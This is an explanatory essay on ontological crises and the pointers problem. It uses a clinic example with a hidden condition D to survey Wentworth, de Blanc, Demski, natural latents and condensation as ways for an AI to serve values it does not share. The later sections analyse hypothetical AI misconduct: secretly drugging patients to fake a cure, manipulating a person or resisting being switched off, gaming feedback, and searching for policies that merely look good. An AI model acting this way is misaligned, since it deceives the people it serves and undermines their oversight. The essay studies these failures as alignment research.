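An observer also cannot determine a person's values from her choices alone. She may care about the happiness of people her actions will never affect, and no choice of hers could reveal this. Even when her choices do affect D, they can be consistent with different values. For example, an agent might care nothing for D but value medical records, assigning −0.5 to a record of 000 after the drug, −0.015 to 000 without treatment, and 0 to any record after the therapy. With suitable numbers for the other records, it would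 make every choice that an agent minimising D would make. Their choices would differ only once their beliefs changed. If they learned that the drug also cures D in some patients, the agent minimising D would rate the drug more highly, while the other would have no reason to.

More seriously, some of the variables may not correspond to anything. Wentworth calls it a "type error" to speak of his values actually being satisfied, because they are defined only within his model. That seems too strong as a general claim, and he partly takes it back. Trees form a pattern that an alien with different concepts could recognise, since examining one tree tells you something about the next. A wish for more trees can therefore come true in a fairly ordinary sense, but it is much less clear what could satisfy a wish about ghosts.

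### The happiness of ghosts

Wentworth supposes that he values the happiness of ghosts, and asks what an AI should do on his behalf if ghosts don't exist. Demski discussed the example in his own *The Pointers Problem* in 2021 because he thought it had confused people. At first there seems to be no problem, since nobody has to worry about the happiness of ghosts that don't exist.

So Demski makes the ghosts matter more. In this version, you and almost everyone you know try to please the ghosts of your ancestors, and you would cite the ghosts to explain why people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives. If you then learned that there are no ghosts, you would lose your stated reasons for nearly everything you do.

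Learning that ghosts don't exist needn't be a crisis for someone whose values depend on them. Her beliefs may already include what she would do in a world without ghosts, even if she rarely mentions it. In that case her values cover both possibilities, and she only learns which part of her values applies.

In Demski's final version, you wouldn't know what to do with yourself. You would settle on something eventually, but from where you stand now you don't trust that it would be good. He lists three possible reactions:

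- **Keep the values and drop the explanation.** You go on thinking that lying is wrong, though no longer because it upsets anybody's ghost.
- **Drop whatever the ghosts justified.** You keep physical pleasure, beauty and dancing (except at ceremonies), and attach little value to truth, family or hard work.
- **Sort through them.** You try to work out which of these values you would have come to hold anyway, and which exist only because belief in ghosts warped your judgement.

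The third reaction sounds the most sensible, but it requires judging what you would have valued in a life you didn't lead. Demski says you need philosophical help at this point, but he doesn't say what that help should be. If we read the ghosts as characters in a fictional world, as Wentworth suggests for other latent variables, questions about their happiness would have answers, but no one would have a reason to act on those answers.

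A patient who wants to be rid of D faces the same choice if she comes to believe that D was only a convenient summary of the symptoms. She might keep the value by wanting the symptoms gone, which favours the drug if both treatments affect the symptoms as before. She might instead want not to be vulnerable to the symptoms, in which case the therapy could still be better. If she drops the value, neither treatment is worth anything to her.

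This is more awkward if she is unsure whether D exists. Suppose she thinks D exists with probability p, cares only about D if it does, and is indifferent to everything if it doesn't. The therapy's expected gain is then 0.5p and the drug's is zero, so she chooses the therapy whenever p is above zero. Similarly, someone whose values all depended on ghosts would keep serving them even if she thought there was only a one-in-a-million chance that they existed.

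She can avoid this by also caring about something in the case where D doesn't exist, but then she has to compare the two cases, and no amount of medical data can settle how. Suppose she would care about symptoms if there were no D, and the drug's advantage would then be 0.6 symptoms. If she counts D as being as bad as one symptom, she should choose the therapy when p is above 0.55. If she counts it as being as bad as three, the threshold falls to 0.29.

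### Carrying a utility function into a new model

An agent that valued only its own sensor readings would never have this problem, because those readings stay the same when it changes its model. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, works this way and maximises a reward signal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, rejects this solution because people who build an agent want it to change its surroundings. The signal is only a proxy for that change, and the agent might manipulate it.

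An agent with wider concerns faces what de Blanc calls an *ontological crisis* when it replaces its model. Suppose its goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, and may not appear at all, its utility function no longer has any inputs.

De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one and applying the old utilities to those. The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. In each step the agent acts, the model moves to its next state with some probability, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. The function φ translates new-model states into old-model states, and ψ translates back. Both can give probabilities over states instead of single states.

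The agent chooses φ and ψ so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible:

1. It translates a new state into the old model, takes an action there, and translates the result back. This should match what the new model predicts for that action. The same should hold in the opposite direction.
2. It translates a new state into the old model and reads off the sensor probabilities. These should match the new model's, and again vice versa.
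3. It measures every mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same quantity that gave the extra message length in bits-back coding, and looks for the φ and ψ with the smallest total.
4. The new utility of a state s is then the average of the old utilities, Σ φ(old state | s) U(old state).

De Blanc tests this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It thinks the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five. A simple search from random starting points found several local optima. The translation below is the best result of ten runs. The last column is a variation that applies the same translation to an agent whose goal was to stand on the third of the four squares.

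| New square | Old square | Utility, goal: right end | Utility, goal: old third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent with the original goal still walks to the right end, as one would hope. The other agent heads for the fourth square, next to the right end, and values the middle square half as much. That is reasonable, but if its goal had really been to be two steps from the left end, it should have gone to the middle.

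Translating an old state into the new model and back recovers the two ends almost perfectly, and the inner squares with about 85% probability. The corridor is an easy case, because the two models are nearly the same and the sensors identify the ends. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It isn't practical for large models, and it doesn't cover cases where the agent's sensors change or the new model is continuous.

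The clinic example shows a further limitation. Suppose an agent that minimises D adopts a new model whose only states are the eight symptom patterns. Any translation has to give 000 a single utility, but that utility should be −0.015 for untreated patients and −0.5 for patients who took the drug. The agent could split 000 into treated and untreated states and value them differently, but it no longer has the belief in D that explained why their values should differ.

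The search also returns its best translation, even if that translation is poor. If the old model contained ghosts and the new one doesn't, the method would still look for whatever in the new model behaves most like a ghost. A large remaining mismatch might serve as a warning, but de Blanc doesn't say how large is too large.

### Utilities on propositions

De Blanc makes the questionable assumption that utilities belong to the complete states of a model. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, describes a common view he calls *reductive utility*, in which the basic objects are worlds, each a complete physical description of how things might be. A utility function assigns a number to each world, and the utility of anything less specific is an average over worlds. If the worlds consist of quarks and the agent values beauty, its utility function has to contain a method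 for detecting beauty in an arrangement of quarks, and it no longer has the inputs it needs if the agent adopts a physics without quarks.

Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker worked out an alternative in the 1960s. The agent has a probability P and a desirability U for each proposition it can entertain. For two propositions A and B that can't both be true, and aren't both impossible, the desirabilities must satisfy

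U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose the doctor gives "the patient has D" a desirability of −1 and "the patient doesn't have D" a desirability of 0, and cares about nothing else. For untreated patients, the pattern 110 then has desirability −0.8 and 111 has −0.985. By the formula, "the patient has at least two symptoms" has

[0.26 × (−0.985) + 0.24 × (−0.8)] / 0.5 = −0.90.

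The desirability calculation uses only propositions, which need not divide up a set of complete worlds. Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms assume that any proposition can be made more specific. A claim about depression is then no less basic than a claim about quarks, and an agent that changes its theory of physics can still assign the same desirability to "my sister is happy".

Demski also uses the framework for values that no finite set of observations could settle. For example, an agent might get a utility of 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program reading through an endless history without a press could never report −10. But the agent can calculate its expected utility from probabilities, without reading the history. If it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it never presses the button, and spreads the rest over the days as 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, its expected utility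 is 0 at the start, −3.3 after one day without a press and −6 after two, which gives it a reason to press now.

A reviewer commenting on Demski's post is not convinced. If a randomly chosen computer program presses the button when it finishes running, the agent can calculate the probability of a press on any given day, but no algorithm can calculate the probability that the button is ever pressed. The reviewer accepts that the problem of changing models is real, but thinks Jeffrey and Bolker offer "only some hint of a solution at best". A full solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their desirabilities.

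In the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, an agent can leave out anything it considers impossible, which matters for the ghosts. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) compares the framework with Leonard Savage's older theory, in which an agent must rank even absurd arrangements, such as a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. The paper counts being able to leave out impossible things as an advantage, but doesn't claim that the framework solves every problem for agents that are part of the world they reason about.

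Leaving out propositions an agent considers impossible works well for someone who thinks ghosts probably exist but isn't certain. Suppose she gives them a probability of 0.9, and telling the truth has desirability 1 if they exist and 0.2 if they don't. Its overall desirability is then 0.92. If she learns that there are no ghosts, it drops to 0.2, a value she had already assigned. But if she had been certain that ghosts exist, "I tell the truth and there are no ghosts" would not have been among her propositions and would have had no desirability. On learning that there are none, she would most need a value for telling the truth, and the framework wouldn't give her one.

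An agent's values can be coherent whether or not the variables they depend on exist. It can have coherent desirabilities for propositions about ghosts, or about some further fact about an ideal gas's temperature that the particles' velocities don't determine. An agent with coherent values can therefore still spend its life pursuing something that doesn't exist.

### Many partial motives

A commenter on Demski's post doubts that people would have a crisis. On this view, a person's decisions come from many separate influences, which the commenter calls "value shards", rather than from one utility function. Only a few of these shards involve ghosts. If she learns that ghosts aren't real, those few stop affecting her decisions and the others continue as before. She keeps protecting her family, because most of what makes her do so never depended on her ancestors.

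This seems right about most people most of the time, but a belief that supplies a modest share of a person's motives can still decide close cases. Someone who explains her honesty by her ancestors probably also likes people to trust her. Suppose her reasons for telling a cousin the truth are worth 3 for the ancestors' sake, 2 for his trust and 2 because she dislikes lying. If lying would gain her 3, her reasons outweigh the gain by 4 with the ancestors and by 1 without them, so she tells the truth either way. If lying would gain her 5, her reasons outweigh the gain by 2 with the ancestors but fall short by 1 without them, so she tells the truth only if she believes in them.

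Another commenter thinks that less of what a person values may depend on ghosts than it seems. Someone who lights incense for the dead may also do it because her neighbours do, or because she likes the smell. Since ghosts don't exist, something else must explain why she does it, and that explanation may include a value she would want to keep.

The objection is stronger because an agent only has to calculate the difference in utility between its options, not its whole utility. *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* gives the example of choosing between two dishes for lunch, which doesn't affect most of what a person cares about. If an agent's utility is a sum of terms and an action affects only one of them, she can ignore the rest, including any about ghosts. But this doesn't help in Demski's version of the ghost example, where the agent believed that almost everything she did affected her ancestors.

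The objection is also about people, and it may not apply to a machine whose designers gave it a single goal defined by one latent variable. Even for people, it assumes that most of their latent variables survive a change of theory. Someone who stops believing in ghosts still believes in trees, friends and pain. If a better theory replaced many of her concepts at once, she would have fewer motives left that didn't depend on them. The remaining motives would determine what she does next, whether or not she would approve of it on reflection, which is what worried the person in Demski's final version.

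## Helping an agent whose latent variables one does not share

A person who wants to be rid of a hidden condition may have to rely on a helper whose model doesn't include it. In *The Pointers Problem*, Demski gives the example of an AI that understands every symptom of depression but has no concept of depression. Suppose the network account is right, but people can't keep all the symptoms and links in mind, so they think of depression as one hidden condition and want it gone. The AI ought to be able to help them more than they can help themselves, but it isn't obvious what it should aim at.

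### Two bad answers

The AI could aim to make people believe that depression has been cured. This is a definite target because people's beliefs are part of the world the AI models.

Suppose it secretly gives all the clinic's patients the drug that removes the three symptoms but doesn't treat D. A doctor who sees the pattern 000 and doesn't know about the drug puts the probability of D at 0.004/0.26, or 1.5%. If someone told her about the drug, she would put it at 50% using the same model. Every patient on the drug shows 000 whether or not he has D, so she learns nothing about D from the pattern and is back at her prior. If she also learned that a patient had all three symptoms before taking the drug, she would put the probability at 98.5%.

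Her model gives a sensible answer once she has the facts, so the AI could aim instead at the estimate she would make if she knew everything it knows about the treatment. This rules out the secret drug, but it leads to the other bad answer, in which the AI adopts her model and plans with it. Demski objects that the AI would then perform poorly, because it would be throwing away what it knows.

An AI that planned with the doctor's model would never recommend the pill that removes only the first symptom as a treatment for D, because in her model the pill can't affect D. But if the patients really have the network, the pill also makes the other two symptoms rarer. In the long run, 52% of patients have neither of them, 32% have one and 16% have both. The doctor, who knows about the pill and ignores the first symptom, would put the probability of D at 6%, 50% and 94% in these three groups. Her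 average probability of D would fall from 50% to 34%. By her own reckoning, the pill would have cured about a third of the patients with D, which is impossible in her model.

### Natural latents

As Demski describes it, Wentworth suggests treating the two models as two languages and looking for the most faithful translation between them. De Blanc's method for an agent that changes its own model is similar, but it returns its best translation even when that translation is poor. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when a good translation must exist.

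They imagine two Bayesians, Alice and Bob, who model the same two observed variables, X₁ and X₂. Each of these can be a large collection of measurements. Alice's model has a latent variable A and Bob's has a latent variable B, which may be quite different. Wentworth and Lorell assume two things:

- **Agreement on observables.** Both models give X₁ and X₂ the same joint distribution.
- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent given A, and also independent given B. This is local independence.

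Alice wants to be sure that A is a function of B, whatever latent variable Bob uses. According to the theorem, she can be sure exactly when A also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that X₁ and X₂ each determine A on their own. A latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*.

Temperature comes close. Two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium each contain so many particles that we would estimate almost exactly the same temperature from either one. Once we know the temperature, the details of one chunk don't help us predict the details of the other.

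The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Given the value of B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything calculated from X₁ is independent of anything calculated from X₂. But Alice can calculate A from either of them, and she always gets the same result. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so A is fixed once B is fixed.

For the other direction, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable. Once X₁ is fixed, nothing is left in it that could be correlated with X₂, so mediation holds trivially. He can also use X₂, for the same reason. If A has to be a function of whatever Bob chooses, it has to be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

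If B is also a natural latent, each variable determines the other, and Alice and Bob have the same concept under two names. Wentworth and Lorell suggest such shared concepts may be common. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the likely meanings before hearing it.

Real cases are approximate, and the theorem allows for that. Let ε_red be the largest uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains after seeing only X₁ or only X₂. Let ε_med measure how far X₁ and X₂ are from being independent given B. Then

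H(A | B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A that remains for someone who knows B.

Their worked example is a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally likely at the start. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the first, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The flips are exactly independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero, and knowing the bias must leave no more than about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

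### Whether D is a natural latent

D satisfies mediation by construction, but it falls well short of redundancy. After seeing one symptom, the doctor still has a 20% chance of being wrong about D, which is 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The theorem then guarantees only that Bob's variable leaves at most 1.44 bits of uncertainty about D, which is uninformative because D has only one bit to begin with. Splitting the three symptoms into a group of one and a group of two doesn't help, since the bound is then 0.72 + 0.54 = 1.26 bits, still more than one.

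Bob can have a latent variable that leaves D uncertain, so a cleverer proof wouldn't help. For example, his latent variable could be the first two symptoms. Once they are fixed, only the third can vary, so local independence holds, but someone who knows those two symptoms still has 0.54 bits of uncertainty about D.

The situation improves quickly with more symptoms of the same kind. The table splits the symptoms in half and treats each half as one observed variable.

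| Symptoms recorded | Uncertainty about D from one half (bits) | Most that Bob's variable can leave (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.065 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

Grouping the symptoms matters because a single symptom leaves 0.72 bits no matter how many others there are. Wentworth and Lorell also recommend grouping for a die of unknown bias, where two batches of 500 rolls give a much better bound than 1,000 separate rolls.

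The clinic may not need forty symptoms. If D is permanent and the three symptoms come and go independently from week to week, seven weeks of records contain 21 observations of a patient, and two such periods nearly satisfy redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell give a similar example, a system in which one component lasts while the rest gets scrambled. If the patients have the network instead, nothing lasts, so two weeks far enough apart are practically independent. The only natural latent between them is then a constant, and the records contain nothing that "D" could translate into.

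The redundancy condition is a problem for anyone who believes in D as an extra fact. A variable that satisfies it exactly is a function of X₁, so it can't differ while everything observed stays the same, and by Demski's definition it isn't an extra fact. The approximate theorem lets D vary only a little. The guarantee therefore covers hidden variables to the extent that the observations determine them, and such variables are not the hardest to translate.

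Demski's example also fits the assumption of agreement poorly. D isn't natural with three symptoms, where the model with D and the network give the same table. It would be natural with twenty, but the two models disagree once there are four or more. Wentworth and Lorell allow Alice and Bob to disagree about other observations, so the theorem could apply to some part of the evidence on which they agree. But people want the AI's help because it knows things about the symptoms that they don't.

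A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes one fixed distribution, and a helper's actions can change the distribution. With twenty symptoms, an AI could translate "has D" as "has more than half of the first ten symptoms" and seldom be wrong about untreated patients. But a drug that removed every symptom would then count as a cure, whether or not the patient still had D. A doctor who saw none of the twenty symptoms and didn't know about the drug would put the probability of D at about one in a trillion. If she knew about the drug, she would still say 50%. Extra symptoms therefore make the translation more accurate for an AI that only observes, but they also make a doctor who doesn't know about the drug more confident that a treated patient doesn't have D. A translation would be safe to act on only if it also held for treated patients.

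The theorem also shows only that a function from B to A exists. As Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge, Alice and Bob still have to work out which of their words refer to which natural latents.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat reaches a similar conclusion in his theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, by studying what makes a description easy to use. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerks keep the answers in notebooks and tag each notebook with the questions it is relevant to. When a visitor has asked all her questions, a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

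A notebook with several tags contains information that several answers share. For example, a notebook on differential equations might help answer questions about both fluids and animal populations. Separate notebooks suit the desk better than ordinary compression, which could pack all the answers into one unreadable block, because a clerk would have to fetch the whole block for every visitor.

In the theory, the questions are *given variables*, the notebooks are latent variables, and entropy replaces length. A notebook with more tags can help decode one with fewer. The clerks can't fetch less than the entropy of the answers, however they organise the notebooks. If they reach this limit for every set of questions, the notebooks are a *perfect condensation*.

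Eisenstat's theorem compares two perfect condensations of the same given variables. For any set of tags, the notebooks in the first system that have at least those tags together determine the corresponding notebooks in the second, and vice versa. The two systems may distribute information differently among their notebooks, but the information common to any set of given variables is the same in both. An approximate version covers systems that come close to the limit.

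A perfect condensation requires each given variable to determine, on its own, every latent variable that contributes to it. This is the redundancy requirement again, so D has the same problem. The table compares the bits fetched with separate notebooks for the symptoms to those fetched with a system that has a shared notebook for D. The last row assumes that the clinic records twenty symptoms.

| Symptoms asked about | Lower limit | Separate notebooks | Shared notebook for D |
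|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 2.44 |
| 3 | 2.76 | 3.00 | 3.17 |
| 20 | 15.43 | 20.00 | 15.44 |

The notebook for D always uses extra bits, equal to the uncertainty about D that remains after the answers are known. Bits-back coding recovers this surplus. The notebook is not worthwhile for three symptoms, but it becomes worthwhile when a visitor asks about four at once, and for all twenty the surplus is almost zero. When a visitor asks about only one symptom, the surplus is 0.72 bits. As with natural latents, it helps to treat ten symptoms as a single question, which cuts the surplus to 0.065 bits.

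Some data have no perfect condensation, even approximately. Suppose two people each flip a fair coin, and the three questions are how the first coin landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Any two answers are independent, so no notebook could hold information common to both, and each answer needs its own one-bit notebook. When a visitor asks all three questions, the clerk has to fetch three bits, even though any two answers determine the third.

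*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) therefore uses looser conditions. For example, a latent variable no longer has to follow from each given variable alone, as long as enough of the given variables together nearly determine it. If the latent variables within each system are also sufficiently distinct from one another, they match one to one across the two systems. Without that condition, each latent variable in one system still nearly follows from a small set of latent variables in the other.

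One of his examples is a random walk, a path that moves up or down at random at each step. One person summarises it by its position at certain moments, and another chooses different moments. The two lists have no positions in common, but each position can be roughly predicted from a few on the other list. A similar correspondence might be enough for depression, where people's single variable could correspond to a handful of the AI's, even if none of them was depression on its own.

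Eisenstat says he would like better examples. His most detailed one, which he calls rather artificial, uses dice with random biases, and each observation is the sum of the rolls of a few dice. Demski has doubts about the theory as a model of thinking. It counts the effort of fetching information but ignores the effort of reasoning with it. Its results also depend on the rules that visitors ask several questions at once and that clerks fetch every notebook with a matching tag, and he finds these rules hard to justify except by the results.

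Demski (2026) points out in *Condensation and relevance* that both theories also need a few variables that the agents already share, such as the readings of scientific instruments, from which to derive other shared concepts. The agents needn't observe these variables directly, but they have to agree that the variables exist. For depression, hours of sleep would qualify. Low mood and feelings of worthlessness are more doubtful, since an AI that lacked a concept of depression might lack those concepts too.

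### Gases, dogs and honesty

*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) objects that Wentworth and Lorell keep using gases, dogs, trees and biased coins as examples, and rarely discuss friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. Yet much of the interest in natural latents comes from the hope that they will help AI systems understand human values, which involve concepts like friendship and goodness. The post also objects that the mathematics is too loosely connected to the examples, and proposes a list of concepts on which to test each new piece of the theory. The list starts with balls and oranges, goes on to a particular dog called Fido, and ends with monogamy and consciousness.

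Readers of the post suggested harder cases, such as chairs. A rocking chair, a bar stool and an aeroplane seat have little in common physically, but people group them together because one person can sit on each. Unlike the category of dogs, this one depends on what people want to do, so an AI that never sits might have no use for it.

Another was honesty. An ant trap deceives ants into carrying home poison they believe is food, but few people would call the person who set it dishonest. The reader who raised this suspects that honesty applies only between agents who communicate as rough equals. If so, a far more capable AI might not think it applied to its dealings with us. Someone else replied that calling behaviour "honest" partly means calling it good, so an ambush in wartime is at most a borderline case of dishonesty.

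This matters for depression because calling a state a disorder partly means saying that it is bad for the person. A natural latent between two sets of symptoms could capture what the symptoms have in common, but would leave out that judgement. The criticism doesn't affect the theorems themselves, but it does mean there is little evidence for applying them to the things people care about most.

### Tracking the truth by the person's own lights

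Demski thinks translation is almost the right idea. There may be no good translation, in which case he wants the helper to fail gracefully rather than use the best one available. He also doubts that the person who needs help has reason to ask for a faithful translation.

He proposes that she ask instead whether, according to her own model, the helper's estimate correlates robustly with the true value of the variable she cares about. Correlation with her own estimate is the wrong test, because the helper could achieve it by fooling her.

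The helper can do better than the doctor by this standard. According to her model, the estimates she makes from three symptoms have a correlation of 0.81 with D. Suppose the helper uses a brain scan that she believes is right 95% of the time, both for patients who have D and for those who don't. The scan's result then has a correlation of 0.90 with D, so she should trust it more than her own estimates. If the patients have secretly taken the drug, her estimate is 1.5% for everybody, whether or not they have D, but the scan's correlation is still 0.90, provided that the drug doesn't affect it. The helper doesn't need a variable for D, since it might treat the scan as measuring some pattern of brain activity that makes several symptoms more likely.

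Demski's example is a psychiatrist with a degree in philosophy and a doctorate in psychology who has just won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. Most people would trust this psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed somebody is over their own, even without understanding the theory. A person can have a latent variable in their model without believing that their model of it is the best possible one.

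The proposal avoids both bad answers. It rules out the secret drug, since a doctor who knew about it wouldn't think symptoms tracked D, and it lets the AI use everything it knows. One commenter on Demski's post, who had come to a similar view, thinks we will have to use this approach at some level, whatever else we do. That seems right, because the doctor's values refer to variables in her model and the AI's plans to variables in its own.

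It also gives an answer when D doesn't exist, which is both its attraction and a weakness. Demski says that because hidden variables may not objectively exist, it is up to us to say what would count as a more accurate model of them. But people may disagree about this. Suppose one doctor thinks of D as an infection, and another defines it by how many symptoms a person has in the long run. After a year on the drug, half the patients still have D according to the first doctor, and none do according to the second. The same scan would be an excellent guide to D for one doctor and a poor guide for the other. If no infection exists, no fact makes either doctor wrong, and a helper serving both would have to choose between their views of D.

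Training a helper to meet the standard is another problem. A reply in the comments points out that feedback on a system's outputs can't distinguish a system that has learned the intended concept from one that has learned to predict the feedback. Suppose the doctor grades helpers by whether they agree with her best guess from the symptoms. A helper that predicts her guess gets full marks. The scan result differs from her guess for 14% of patients and loses marks for all of them, although it is correct for more than two-thirds of them (assuming the scan's errors are unrelated to the symptoms).

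The helper also has to find out what she believes and values, and her choices alone don't reveal that. Demski cites a result by Stuart Armstrong, another AI alignment researcher, that preferring simple explanations of her behaviour doesn't solve this and can lead the helper to infer values with good and bad reversed. People often infer one another's beliefs and values correctly, so they presumably rely on assumptions that we could try to give to a machine, though nobody has yet written them down.

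Finally, her beliefs and values can change, and the helper may be able to change them. If it is still unsure what she values, it has a reason to steer her towards values that are easy to satisfy. Demski considers several ways to prevent this:

- It could always serve her as she is at the present moment. Nothing it does now can alter that target, but the target moves, so the helper may undo tomorrow what it did today.
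- It could serve her as she was when she switched it on. This is more stable, but if her views later changed, the helper might manipulate her or stop her from switching it off.
- It could leave manipulation out of its predictions when it makes plans, an idea that Demski thinks comes from Armstrong.

He likes the last idea most, but someone would have to specify which kinds of influence are manipulative. The helper's plans could also go wrong. If it treats Sally, but not Ben, as immune to persuasion when both can be persuaded equally easily, it will expect the same remark to affect them differently and may plan for a reaction that Sally won't have.

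### Following a policy the person would approve of

A person can also be confident that a helper will do good without being confident that it tracks any particular variable. Demski calls this approach *policy approval*. The AI follows a policy that people expect to have good results. That policy might replace the idea of depression entirely if people's own standards of good reasoning allow it.

Suppose there are two treatments, and exactly one of them works for each patient with D. The doctor picks the right one 70% of the time, and she believes the helper picks it 90% of the time. If she chooses the treatment herself, she expects 15% of all patients to still have D afterwards. If she follows the helper, she expects 5%. She can approve of following the helper without knowing how it chooses, or whether its model contains anything like D.

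Her approval of a policy is only as reliable as her understanding of it. She might well agree if the helper proposes to "give a drug after which no patient will have symptoms", which is a true description. But if the helper adds that the drug doesn't affect D, she will expect half the patients to still have it. An AI that searches a great many policies for the one people like best is likely to find one that merely looks good. Demski discusses this under the name "siren worlds". Wentworth's picture-ranking system, which may come to prefer killings that go unreported, has the same problem.

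One remedy is to rely on the judgement people would reach with help. In a *debate*, for example, AI systems argue about a proposal in front of a human judge. This should work if every bad proposal is open to an objection that a person could understand. Demski notes that Armstrong has proposed a hypothesis like this, but it remains unproved, and one commenter is pessimistic about it.

The depression example is a hard test for the hypothesis because Demski stipulated that people can't grasp the linked symptoms. If the AI explains a treatment in terms of the links, they can't follow the explanation, and if it says the treatment removes a hidden condition, it is telling them something false. They could still judge the AI by its results. By that measure it would do fairly well with the pill for the first symptom, which would lower their own estimate of D from 50% to 34%, but it would do better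 by secretly removing all three symptoms, which would lower the estimate to 1.5%.
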